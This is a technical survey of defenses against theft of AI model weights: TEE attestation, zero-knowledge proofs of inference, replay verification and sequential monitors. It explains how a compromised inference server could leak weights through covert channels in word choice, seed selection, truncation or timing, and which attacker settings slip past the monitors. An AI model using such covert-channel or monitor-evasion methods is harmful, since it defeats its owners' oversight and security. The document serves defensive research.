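TEE Anchor, Sakurai's own proposal, is the simplest. The organization signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier, and the key service checks that the identifier in the attestation report matches. In tests, this added about 5 milliseconds. The Arm results came from an emulator because no production hardware was available.

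Most of these methods show that an organization once registered the chip and has not withdrawn its approval. Despite their name, they do not measure where the machine is. If someone moves a server out of the building, its certificate remains valid until the organization revokes it. An attacker could also extract a chip's key before delivery and wait for the buyer to register the chip. Sakurai leaves supply-chain attacks out of scope but suggests resetting a machine's attestation data on arrival. A reset would presumably not help if the attacker had stolen a Milan chip's root secret, because that secret is stored in the chip's fuses.

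Proof of location also depends on who certifies it. A cloud company's certificate is useful to an owner who trusts that company's guards. If the suspected thief is the customer, however, the customer's own certificate is worthless, and the owner would have to send its own guards or a third party's to the customer's building, or keep the weights in its own facility and let the customer send requests.

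## Proofs of correct computation and why they do not hide weights

An attestation report is only as trustworthy as the chip that signed it, and researchers have extracted signing keys from several kinds of chip. Verifiable computation removes the need to trust the chip. The server sends a mathematical proof with its answer, and anyone with the checking software can use the proof to confirm that the answer is correct, even if the server's administrators and chipmakers are all dishonest.

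### Provers and verifiers

The machine that produces the proof is the prover, and whoever checks it is the verifier. For a language model, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the statement to prove as

y = F(W, x, r)

where y is the answer, x is the prompt, W is the weights and r is the random seed that decides how the model samples its words. The verifier does not need the weights. It has a commitment to them, a short value that the provider computes from the weights and publishes in advance. A commitment must be binding, so that the provider cannot swap in other weights later. It can also be hiding, so that nobody learns anything about the weights from it.

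Liao, Wang and colleagues, in *VeriLoRA*, a system for proving that someone fine-tuned a model correctly, define the properties a proof system needs:

- Completeness: an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement.
- Soundness: a dishonest prover cannot convince the verifier of a false one.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

The first two properties are allowed to fail with a probability too small to matter. Zero knowledge requires a program, called a simulator, that can write a fake record of the exchange between prover and verifier without knowing the secret. No efficient test may be able to distinguish the fake record from a real one. If the verifier could have written the record alone, it cannot have learned the secret from it. The simulator doesn't break soundness, because it may choose the verifier's random questions in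 advance, which a real prover may not do.

### Freivalds' check

A method that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s shows how checking can take much less work than computing. Suppose a server has multiplied two matrices, A and B, and returned the product C:

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| C | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |

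The verifier picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. With r = (1, 2),

Br = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23)

A(Br) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143)

Cr = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143)

The two agree. If the server had returned 51 instead of 50, Cr would have been (63, 145) and the verifier would have rejected the product.

With r = (1, 0), the verifier would have missed the error, because the wrong entry gets multiplied by zero. In general, the error is E = C − AB, and a wrong product passes only if Er = 0. If the product is wrong, some row of E has a nonzero entry, say in column j. For any choice of the other entries of r, at most one value of rⱼ makes that row's product with r zero. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/p if the verifier draws each entry of r from p possible values.

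Proof systems normally work in a finite field, the integers from 0 to p − 1 with every result reduced modulo a prime p. Solberg uses a prime of about 2.1 billion. In that field, the chance that one check misses an error is at most 1 in 2.1 billion, and the chance that two independent checks both miss it is at most 1 in about 4.5 × 10¹⁸.

The check avoids more computation as the matrices get larger. Multiplying two n × n matrices the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, or 10¹² when n = 10,000. The check needs three matrix-vector products, which take 3n² = 3 × 10⁸ multiplications, about 3,300 times fewer. However, the verifier has to read all three matrices, and in a language model one of them contains the weights.

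### From one product to a whole model

A proof for a language model has to cover hundreds of matrix products and all the operations between them, without making the verifier read any of it in full. Most recent systems use the sumcheck protocol, which extends the idea behind Freivalds' check. Every entry of a matrix product is a sum, so the prover is making a claim about a very large total. In each round, the verifier replaces one of the variables that number the terms with a random value, and the prover responds with a short polynomial for what remains. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, the version that Liao and colleagues describe takes 42 rounds. The verifier then checks only one value from each matrix, at a random point, against the commitments. A false claim passes only if one of the random values is a root of a particular polynomial, which is very unlikely in a large field.

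Some steps, such as the softmax that turns scores into probabilities, are not sums of products. For these, the prover and verifier agree on a table of permitted input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. The prover can also replace the verifier's random choices with a hash of everything it has sent so far, which makes the proof a file that anyone can check later.

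GPUs compute with floating-point numbers rather than in finite fields, and they round after each step, so the result depends on the order in which they add. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, point out that existing systems therefore prove a fixed-point version of the model, which is a different computation from the one a GPU normally runs. They consider this acceptable for inference, but the server then has to run the fixed-point version too.

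Solberg found that the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, ranks the same token first as the usual 16-bit version at 86.3 percent of positions. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3 percent higher. The integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored at most 1.7 points lower on standard knowledge and mathematics tests.

A small field makes proofs faster, but it also raises the risk that a total will exceed the field's prime and wrap around. A single weighted sum in the model can reach 2²⁹, about a quarter of Solberg's prime. If a total wrapped around, the verifier could not tell two different integers apart, and a cheating prover could exploit that. Solberg therefore had to prove a bound on the numbers in every step.

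### Why a valid proof does not protect the weights

It is tempting to conclude that a zero-knowledge proof of inference would protect a model from theft, since it "hides the weights". It would not, for the following reasons:

1. A machine that computes an answer from ordinary weights must hold them unencrypted while it works.
2. The prover computes with the weights, so it holds them too, whether it is the server itself or a separate machine.
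3. Zero knowledge limits what the verifier can learn from the proof. It puts no limit on what the prover does with its own memory.
4. Copying the weights changes neither the answer nor the proof.

An attacker who controls the prover can copy the weights while still sending a valid proof with every answer. Better soundness doesn't help, because the attacker never proves anything false. The only premise open to dispute is that the prover needs unencrypted weights, since homomorphic encryption could in principle let it compute on encrypted ones.

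Proofs can even make theft easier, because the machines that generate them also need copies of the weights. If proving an answer takes 50 times as much GPU time as computing it, an operator who proves every answer needs about 50 proving GPUs for each serving GPU.

A proof that lacks zero knowledge leaks the weights to the verifier. Solberg's system lacks zero knowledge, and he calculates that about 19,000 proofs are enough to reveal the weights. FlashProve, which Anthropic and several academic cryptographers released in November 2026, hides the weights from the verifier. Its commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs.

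Zero knowledge also requires the prover to mix random data into the proof. A compromised prover could use encrypted weights as some of that data, and the verifier could not tell. A FlashProve proof is about 18.8 megabytes. If the prover controlled one percent of that, it could send out 188 kilobytes of weights with each request, far more than the text of a typical answer. An owner who uses proofs to protect weights should check and delete each proof inside the datacenter.

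### Taking away the server's choice of words

Proofs can still protect weights indirectly by making it harder to smuggle them out inside answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) studies an attacker who controls an inference server and hides the weights in its ordinary responses. This way of sending hidden information inside normal-looking traffic is called a covert channel.

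Suppose the model is equally likely to write "quick" or "fast" at some point. The attacker writes "quick" to send a 0 and "fast" to send a 1. Encrypted weights look like random bits, so the attacker's text has the same statistics as the model's normal text, and nobody can detect the message by reading it. Rinberg and colleagues note that the best methods of this kind hide almost as many bits as the response has bits of randomness.

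Suppose that no answer can leave without a proof that it equals F(W, x, r), where x is the logged prompt, W is the committed weights and r is a committed seed. Only one answer to each prompt can then pass, so the server can no longer encode hidden information in its choice of words.

This works only if the server cannot choose the seed. Otherwise, the server could generate about 1,000 answers to a prompt with different seeds and send the one whose hash starts with the next ten bits of the weights. Each answer would then leak ten bits and still come with a valid proof. In Solberg's system, the seed depends on a number that the client supplies.

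The proof also has to cover everything the server might vary. Solberg's proofs cover the sampling of every token and the rule for when to stop. FlashProve's do not cover sampling, and a FlashProve verifier accepts an answer that the server has cut short. A server that can end a 1,000-token answer anywhere has about 1,000 options, so it can again send about ten bits per answer. At that rate, sending a 1-terabyte model, which contains 8 × 10¹² bits, would take about 800 billion answers. The server can also send a few bits by delaying an answer or refusing to give one.

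Proofs of inference are a useful filter for protecting weights only if the server has no other way to send data out. Rinberg and colleagues also exclude the case where the model itself is designed to reveal its weights, since the correct answer would then contain them. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), of which Rinberg is also the first author, lists internal security among the possible uses of FlashProve.

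### What proofs cost in 2026

In 2025 Rinberg and colleagues ruled out cryptographic proofs because earlier systems took hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2. Proving had already become much faster by then. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, ZKML needed about an hour for a version of GPT-2 with 81 million weights, while zkLLM, published in 2024, proved models with up to 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. The two systems released in November 2026 are much faster. The table gives the speed on a single GPU.

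| System | Model | Text proved | GPU | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One text of 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 44 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | Four texts of 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 65 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One text of 16,384 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 41 |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B | One text of 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 48 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400.7 billion weights) | Batches of 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | H100 | 111 |

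FlashProve is fast on such a large model partly because Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture of experts, which uses only 16.15 billion of its weights for each token. The FlashProve figure also includes input tokens. By default, each proof checks only the token that follows the 1,024-token text, so each checked token takes about nine seconds of GPU time. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer, but uses a looser rule that also accepts tokens other than the model's first choice.

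Computations on longer texts are harder to prove because of attention, the step in which the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. *NanoZK* (2026) identifies attention as the bottleneck in its proofs, and attention accounts for about half of Sable's work at 16,384 tokens.

Proving still takes far longer than inference. Solberg reports that a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports 71 to 93 times for FlashProve, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports 70 to 95. Song compares proving with prefill, in which the model reads a finished text in one pass. Prefill is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating text token by token, according to Rinberg and colleagues. Using Song's figures, a FlashProve proof would take roughly 7 to 31 times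 as long as generation.

At public GPU prices, a Sable proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. The proof is 134.8 MiB, and one processor core takes 19 seconds to check it. The FlashProve team proved the soundness and zero knowledge of its protocol in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but only tested the programs that implement it. A bug in the checking program could cause it to accept a false proof.

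The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* judged in June 2026 that proofs for language models were early-stage infrastructure and could not simply replace ordinary serving. That is still true for a company that wants to prove every answer. But a server would need a very large number of answers to smuggle out the weights, so proving a random sample might be enough to catch it. Proving one percent of answers after the fact would add roughly 40 to 95 percent to the computing bill. A server that tampered with 500 answers would have less than a 1 percent chance of escaping notice. If it hid one bit in each token of 1,000-token answers, it would by then have sent about 60 kilobytes of a file that may be a terabyte or more. For sampling to work, the server would have to commit to its answers before it learned which ones the verifier had picked.

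### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

Several proposals from 2026 reduce the overhead by checking only part of the computation. Most aim to stop a provider from charging for a good model and running a cheaper one. This is much easier than stopping a leak, because running the wrong model makes almost every number wrong, whereas a server can hide data by changing only a few.

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the server commits to the value of every neuron in the network. The verifier picks a random output neuron and checks that its value follows from the neurons that feed into it. It then picks one of those neurons at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. The team first considered checking neurons at random, but found that a different model's values usually diverge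 only in the late layers, so a random check would often miss the difference.

This takes milliseconds instead of minutes. In tests on an image classifier and Llama 2 7B, the method always detected a model that behaved very differently, and two natural ways of forging the values failed. But the guarantee rests on experiments like these, and the revealed values leak information about the model. The method also would not close a covert channel, because a server that runs the right model and changes only which word it picks still has correct values for every neuron.

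Song's FlashProve-Next keeps zero knowledge as a goal and checks the floating-point computation that the server really ran, within a tolerance for rounding. It tests randomly chosen blocks of the computation and randomly chosen tokens. If a share σ of the blocks is bad, the chance that k random samples miss all of them is

(1 − σ)ᵏ

With σ = 0.5 and k = 105, this probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. It must be that small because a dishonest provider could retry a proof up to 2⁶⁴ times until one passed. Detecting smaller shares takes more samples. The system needs 315 samples in total at σ = 0.5 and 2,073 at σ = 0.1, where proving takes about 6.6 times as much work.

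At the default setting, a provider can replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song lists small changes to the output and to the sampling among the things the system does not try to prevent, and these are exactly the changes a weight thief would make. The savings also mostly haven't been achieved yet, since a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a GPU.

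Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose similar spot checks for training, also on the actual floating-point arithmetic. They estimate that the checks would add 2 to 10 percent to the costs of the company doing the training, excluding the proofs, and that a working prototype is about three years away. VeriLoRA, the best existing system for fine-tuning, takes about 250 seconds to prove one step on a model with 13 billion weights. In both cases, the company doing the training has the weights throughout.

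### Letting a TEE use an untrusted GPU

Before GPUs had a confidential mode, researchers tried to combine a small TEE with a fast but untrusted GPU. The best-known attempt is Slalom, which Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh of Stanford University published in 2019. Slalom runs a neural network in an SGX enclave but sends the matrix multiplications to an ordinary GPU, then checks the results with a version of Freivalds' method.

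The weights W stay the same from one request to the next, so the enclave can pick a secret random vector s and compute sW once. When the GPU returns y = Wx, the enclave compares s·y with (sW)·x. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, that takes 20,000 multiplications instead of 100 million.

Slalom can also hide the user's data from the GPU. The enclave picks a random vector r and computes Wr in advance. It sends x + r to the GPU, gets back W(x + r) and subtracts Wr to get Wx. Slalom handled 6 to 20 times as many requests as running everything in the enclave when it only checked the GPU's work, and 4 to 11 times as many when it also hid the data. But the GPU has the real weights, so whoever controls it can copy them.

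The same trick doesn't work for weights. If the enclave gave the GPU W + R, where R is a random matrix, it would have to subtract Rx from the result. It cannot compute Rx in advance because x is different for every token, and computing it on the spot takes as much work as computing Wx.

Later designs disguised the weights in ways that take less computation to undo, such as shuffling the rows of a matrix and multiplying each by a secret number. These disguises preserve much of the information in the weights. For example, multiplying the row (3, 4) by 5 gives (15, 20), which points in the same direction. *Game of Arrows*, a 2025 USENIX Security paper, used this to attack private models fine-tuned from public ones. Fine-tuning changes each row only slightly, so an attacker can match each disguised row to the public row with the closest direction and undo the disguise. The attack worked on every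 lightweight scheme tested. A model trained from scratch is less vulnerable because the attacker has no related public model to compare it with.

Some designs avoid preparing a fresh r every time by mixing their noise from a small fixed set of vectors. An attacker can send the same prompt repeatedly and subtract one disguised input from another, which cancels the real input and leaves only noise. After enough repetitions, the attacker knows every form the noise can take and can remove it. Saini and colleagues used this attack to recover the secrets of one layer of Llama 3 8B in about six minutes.

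Even if the weights were perfectly disguised, the GPU's operator could recover them by seeing a layer's real inputs and outputs. With 10,000 independent pairs of x and Wx, the operator could solve for the entire matrix W using ordinary linear algebra, and a busy server can process 10,000 tokens in seconds. A design therefore has to hide the intermediate results as well as the weights. For a datacenter, a confidential GPU is now a simpler choice and usually runs only a few percent slower.

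### Computing with weights the machine cannot read

The first premise of the argument above does not hold for multiparty computation or homomorphic encryption, which let a machine calculate with weights it cannot read.

In multiparty computation, two or more machines each hold a random-looking share of every secret number. Working modulo 101, for example, two machines could store the weight 7 as the shares 60 and 48, which add up to 108, or 7 modulo 101. Neither share alone reveals anything about the weight. To multiply the weight by a known input of 3, each machine multiplies its own share by 3, getting 79 and 43, which add up to 21 modulo 101.

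The inputs to each layer have to stay secret too, for the reason just given, so the machines must also split x into shares. The product is then

(w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₁x₂ + w₂x₁ + w₂x₂

Neither machine can compute the two middle terms alone, so they have to exchange messages at every layer for every token. If each of a model's 64 layers needed ten exchanges of one millisecond each, the machines would spend 0.64 seconds per token waiting for messages.

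Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, built a check on top of SIGMA, a multiparty computation system for language models. With this system, one pass through Llama 2 7B was about 15 times faster than with the best zero-knowledge proof they compared it with. But they describe such proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, so the multiparty version was probably still at least a hundred times slower than ordinary inference.

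*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) reports a protocol 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, in which two servers do no more work than they would for ordinary inference. A client needs only 179 megabytes of storage to use Llama 2 70B this way. The protocol hides the client's questions from the servers but not the weights, which are public. Pal and colleagues also assume public weights. These speeds are therefore little evidence of how much computation it would take to hide the weights.

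Multiparty computation also does not protect the weights if the machines' operators work together. Two servers in one datacenter usually have the same administrators, who could add the shares to recover the weights. The owner would need two independent organizations to run the servers, with a fast connection between them, and would still have to trust that no attacker breaks into both.

Homomorphic encryption needs only one machine. The owner encrypts the weights and keeps the key, and the server computes an encrypted answer. This is very slow because the encrypted numbers are much larger than the originals. Each operation also adds a little noise, and the server has to run a slow procedure to reduce the noise before it corrupts the result.

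The owner also has to run a trusted machine that decrypts the answers. A dishonest server could send that machine a piece of the encrypted weights in place of an answer and get it back decrypted. To prevent this, the machine would need a proof that each item is the answer to a logged request. The prover would then have to cover every operation on the enlarged, encrypted numbers, so the computational overhead of the proof would multiply that of the encryption.

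## Checking a server's answers against a trusted re-run

The owner of the weights can check a suspect server by giving the same request to a second machine and comparing the two answers. This method, called replay verification, takes far less computing than a cryptographic proof, which is meant for people who cannot run the model themselves. However, the second machine needs its own copy of the weights, and the owner has to trust it.

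The threat is the covert channel described in the previous section. A compromised inference server hides weight data in its ordinary answers, and an accomplice posing as a customer collects those answers.

Rinberg and colleagues published a design against this in November 2025 and revised it in March 2026. It works in four steps:

1. A gateway between the server and its users logs every prompt and answer, the random seed behind the answer, and the version of the model and code.
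2. A secret random process picks a small share of the logged answers.
3. An isolated verifier runs the model again on the chosen prompts, with the same seeds.
4. The verifier compares its tokens with those the server sent, and security staff investigate unusual differences.

The number of answers to check depends on the share that carry hidden data, and hardly at all on total traffic. If 1 percent do, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one. Because a single such answer may not be enough to prove anything, the checker may need more of them, and a sample of about 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100.

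### How a seed fixes each token

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability, and the server then has to draw one token at random according to those probabilities. Most serving programs use the Gumbel-max method for this, as Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, explain. The program adds random noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest total:

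total for token i = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the logit, T is the temperature (a setting that controls how varied the text is) and gᵢ is random noise drawn from the Gumbel distribution. Using this distribution makes the chance of choosing each token exactly equal to its probability under the model. A pseudorandom generator produces the noise, so anyone with the seed can compute the same values.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the temperature is 1:

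| Token | Logit | Probability | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quick | 2.0 | 47% | −0.3 | 1.7 |
| fast | 1.9 | 43% | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| rapid | 0.5 | 10% | 0.9 | 1.4 |

With this seed, the sampler picks "fast". If a server sent "quick", the model's most likely word, no reader would find it odd, but the re-run would show a mismatch. Without the seed, the verifier could only tell that all three words were plausible.

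### Why checking takes less work than generating

The server has to generate its answer one token at a time, but the verifier already has the whole answer, so it can run the model on the prompt and answer together and get the logits for every position in one parallel pass. It then adds the noise and finds the prescribed token at each position.

Processing many tokens at once, as a re-run does, makes much better use of a GPU. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain at three to five times the throughput. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that input tokens, which a server also processes in parallel, cost about a third as much as generated ones. Replaying 1 percent of answers would therefore add roughly 0.2 to 0.3 percent to the computing bill, compared with 40 to 95 percent for proving the same share.

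The single pass also keeps one mismatch from causing others. If the verifier generated its own answer and chose "fast" where the server had chosen "quick", the two texts would soon diverge. In the single pass, the model predicts each token from the server's earlier tokens, so the verifier judges each position separately.

### Why honest servers fail an exact comparison

A mismatch doesn't prove tampering, because the two machines usually compute different logits anyway. A GPU's rounding depends on the order in which it adds numbers. For example, with three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100 because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

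The order depends on factors unrelated to the request. The most common is the batch size, the number of requests the GPU is handling together, which changes from moment to moment. The GPU model, the software version and the number of GPUs sharing the work also matter. Mixture-of-experts models may be more sensitive, because a tiny change can send a token to a different set of weights.

Rounding rarely changes the chosen token. In the example, "fast" wins by 0.6, far more than any rounding error. But another seed might give the noise values 0.21, 0.30 and −0.40, for totals of 2.21, 2.20 and 0.10. "Quick" would then win by only 0.01, and a small rounding difference in the logits could make "fast" win on the verifier.

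Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly, and that where a token didn't match, there were typically only two or three candidates. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed. They arranged the answers as a tree in which answers share a path until they differ, and about 5 percent of its points branched. With Llama 3.1 8B on their own machine, only 0.2 percent did. A verifier has to tolerate more mismatches from honest servers when the service is busier and more varied.

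### Scoring a mismatch

Honest mismatches happen at near-ties, so the size of a mismatch is more informative than its existence. The DiFR score is the verifier's total for the token the seed prescribes minus its total for the token the server sent. In the first example, "fast" scores 0, "quick" scores 2.3 − 1.7 = 0.6 and "rapid" scores 0.9. A token that the sampling rules exclude would score infinity, so the verifier caps each score before averaging over many tokens.

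Karvonen and colleagues designed this score mainly to catch providers that run the wrong model or settings. It needs about 300 tokens to detect that a provider has rounded the model's weights to 4 bits, and a few thousand to detect subtler changes. They also tested a second method, in which the server sends compressed samples of the model's internal values. That method needs only a few tokens to detect the wrong model, but it cannot catch a leak through word choice, because a server can compute correct internal values for any text.

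Rinberg and colleagues turn the gap into a probability. They assume that the verifier's logits differ from the server's by random errors of a typical size, and calculate how likely it is that such errors would make the seed produce the token the server sent. If the probability is above a threshold, they count the token as safe. Otherwise, they classify it by its rank in the model's list before any noise is added, as suspicious if it is near the top, for example among the first eight or so, and as dangerous if it is further down.

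The method also uses the rank because the probability estimate was unreliable by itself. On the largest model tested, the estimate gave about 0.1 percent of correctly sampled tokens the worst possible score.

### The security game

Cryptographers often define security as a game that an attacker should almost never win. Here, the attacker has two parts, one inside the server and one outside, which can agree on any plan beforehand. The inside part then receives n random bits, which stand in for the weights, and writes an answer to a prompt. A checking rule, called the "warden", either flags the answer or lets it through. The attacker wins if the answer gets through and the outside part recovers all n bits.

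A good warden must flag an honest answer with probability at most α and limit any attacker's probability of winning to at most 2⁻ⁿ + ε, where 2⁻ⁿ is the probability of winning with a blind guess. A warden that flagged every answer would make theft impossible but would exceed the limit on flagging honest answers.

The game has two versions. In the first, the outside half also has the seed, which gives the attacker the most help. The second version withholds the seed from the outside half, and the defender can prove tighter limits. In both, Rinberg and colleagues let the attacker choose the prompts, sampling settings and number of requests, and let the compromised server send anything.

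The defender's side of the game rests on a long list of assumptions:

| Assumption | What goes wrong otherwise | Suggested safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier runs its code correctly | The attacker turns off the check | Simple, closely watched code; a TEE or ordinary processors; several verifiers under separate teams |
| The log records every message correctly, and nobody can change it later | Weights leave in answers that the verifier never sees | Signed hashes of every record, with copies on other systems |
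| The attacker cannot predict or influence which answers the verifier checks | Weights leave in the other answers | Random selection inside a TEE |
| The verifier does not leak the weights itself | The copy on the verifier gets out | Letting nothing out of the verifier except its verdicts |
| The attacker cannot choose or bias the seeds | The server finds seeds whose correct answers carry its message | A trusted random generator, seeds bound to requests, limited retries |
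| Every answer belongs to a logged request | The server sends data unprompted | A gateway that drops unmatched messages |
| There are no side channels, such as the timing of answers | Data leaves without changing the text | Steady pacing and separate limits on traffic |
| Nobody has unrestricted physical access to the hardware | A thief carries off a disk or server | Ordinary physical security |

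The assumption about seeds contradicts another part of the paper, where outside attackers can choose the seeds of their own requests. The paper recommends that operators not let users set seeds, which is the safer reading.

Replay removes the serving software from the TCB for one route, the text of the answers, but adds the verifier, the log, the gateway, the seed generator and the random selection. This is an improvement if those parts are much simpler than the server. The verifier doesn't have to be fast or reachable from the internet, and Rinberg and colleagues suggest an operator could keep it almost entirely offline.

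### Counting the bits that are left

The verifier has to accept some mismatches, so the server keeps a little freedom. The limit on what it can do with that freedom comes from counting. If the verifier would accept any of S different answers to a prompt, then sending one of them conveys at most log₂ S bits, however clever the attacker's code is. When the verifier judges each position separately, this becomes

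bits in an answer ≤ log₂ A₁ + log₂ A₂ + log₂ A₃ + …

where Aₜ is the number of tokens it would accept at position t. A position with one acceptable token adds log₂ 1 = 0 bits, and a position with two adds 1 bit.

From their experiments, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that about 2 percent of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one. An answer of 100 tokens then has two free positions and four acceptable versions, so it can carry 2 bits, or 0.02 bits per token. To send the 8 × 10¹² bits of a 1-terabyte model, the server would need

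8 × 10¹² ÷ 0.02 = 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens

For comparison, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models, handles about 2 × 10¹² tokens a day (Cankaya, 2026, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*). The thief would need all of that traffic for 200 days.

The estimate of 0.02 bits has its own conditions. The outside half must not have the seed, the seed must be longer than the answer, and the noise for each token must depend on the tokens before it. The server must also have too little time to search for answers with an unusual number of free positions. An operator can enforce this last condition by requiring a minimum output speed.

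A stricter arrangement requires the server to request the noise from a trusted machine before each token, so the server cannot look ahead. Rinberg and colleagues prove a separate bound for this case, but their printed formula gives 0.86 bits per token for the same 2 percent, far more than the looser arrangement allows. The formula seems to use the share of tokens outside the server's control as the error rate. If those tokens are instead random guesses from the receiver's point of view, half of them are right by chance, the error rate is 49 percent, and the limit is about 0.0003 bits per token.

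Both figures depend on the assumption that free positions turn up at random and that an attacker can't find prompts with more of them. The paper describes this as a simplification and leaves the issue to later work.

### What remained on a 30-billion-weight model

Rinberg and colleagues measured the limit on four open-weight models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, a small Qwen mixture-of-experts model and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They took 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and generated up to 500 tokens for each with vLLM. For each position, they counted the tokens that the verifier would have accepted. This count doesn't depend on a simulated attacker, so the result covers any method of hiding data in those tokens.

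On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the verifier cut the channel's capacity to less than 0.5 percent of its original value, which slows theft by a factor of more than 200. Stealing a terabyte would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Results were only slightly worse with prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens. However, *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that an attacker can reduce the slowdown to a factor of about 100.

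That comparison makes the defense look stronger than it is because it starts from full capacity, about 16 bits per token, which a server could reach only by picking tokens at random from the whole vocabulary and sending gibberish. Replay cuts this to half a percent, or 0.08 bits per token. If ordinary text has one bit of randomness per token, a thief who kept the output looking ordinary could send at most one bit per token without replay, so replay would slow that thief by a factor of about 12. The absolute rate is more useful, since at 0.08 bits per token, sending a terabyte still takes 10¹⁴ tokens.

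The capacity estimate is also based on the rate of suspicious tokens in honest answers, which was less than 0.5 percent. A server that sent many more of them could leak faster, so the operator has to count them. Rinberg and colleagues suggest limiting users or GPUs that produce too many, but leave the exact rule to each operator.

The paper's abstract puts the false-positive rate, the share of honest tokens that the verifier wrongly flags, below 0.01 percent (10⁻² percent), while the discussion of the result calls it only "minimal". The abstract's figure is easy to misread as 10⁻², which is 1 percent. At 0.01 percent, an honest 500-token answer has a 5 percent chance of at least one false flag. At 1 percent, the chance would be 99 percent, and the flags would be useless.

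### Adding up evidence across answers

Even a 0.01 percent false-positive rate is too high if one flagged token sets off an alarm, because a busy service produces billions of tokens. A patient attacker may also never send a token strange enough to flag. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) addresses both problems by judging whole answers and adding up the evidence.

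In the tests, 41 to 87 percent of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, so counting mismatches is not enough. The size of the gap between the two leading totals is more informative. Where the two were nearly tied, 10 to 40 percent of honest tokens mismatched, compared with fewer than 0.1 percent where the gap was widest. The monitor therefore checks each answer for a mismatch at a gap above some threshold, using seven thresholds at once.

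For each threshold, the operator first measures how often honest answers trigger the event, then takes a cautious upper estimate q. The monitor starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it after every answer by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The stake λ depends only on earlier answers. It stays at zero until the event has been happening more often than q.

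This works like a bet against the server at fair odds. Suppose q is 10 percent and λ is 5, the highest stake the rules allow. An answer with the event multiplies the score by 5.5, and an answer without it multiplies the score by 0.5. For an honest server, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. Three events in a row would raise it to 166, and a fourth to 915.

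The alarm goes off when the average of the seven scores reaches 200. By a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939, a fair bet that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues add half a percent for the chance that bad luck skewed the measurement of the honest rates. The chance of any false alarm over the whole life of the monitor is therefore at most 1 percent, and checking the score after every answer doesn't raise that chance.

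They tested the monitor on four models against two kinds of attacker, using 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each setting. One attacker did not have the seed, so it could not know which token the verifier expected. The other had the seed, and they ran it at three rates:

| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Without the seed: bits per token | Median answers until alarm | With the seed: bits per token | Streams caught within 250 answers |
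|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0.10 | 6 | 0.007 / 0.018 / 0.036 | 0% / 46% / 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.16 | 10 | 0.010 / 0.024 / 0.046 | 0% / 0% / 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.18 | 9 | 0.010 / 0.026 / 0.047 | 6% / 100% / 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.12 | 14 | 0.007 / 0.017 / 0.030 | 0% / 0% / 0% |

The monitor caught every stream from the attacker who lacked the seed and raised no alarms on honest streams. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, it needed a median of 14 checked answers to catch the attacker. If the verifier checks 1 percent of traffic, the server would have sent about 1,400 answers by then. At roughly 280 tokens each, those answers could carry about 6 kilobytes of weights.

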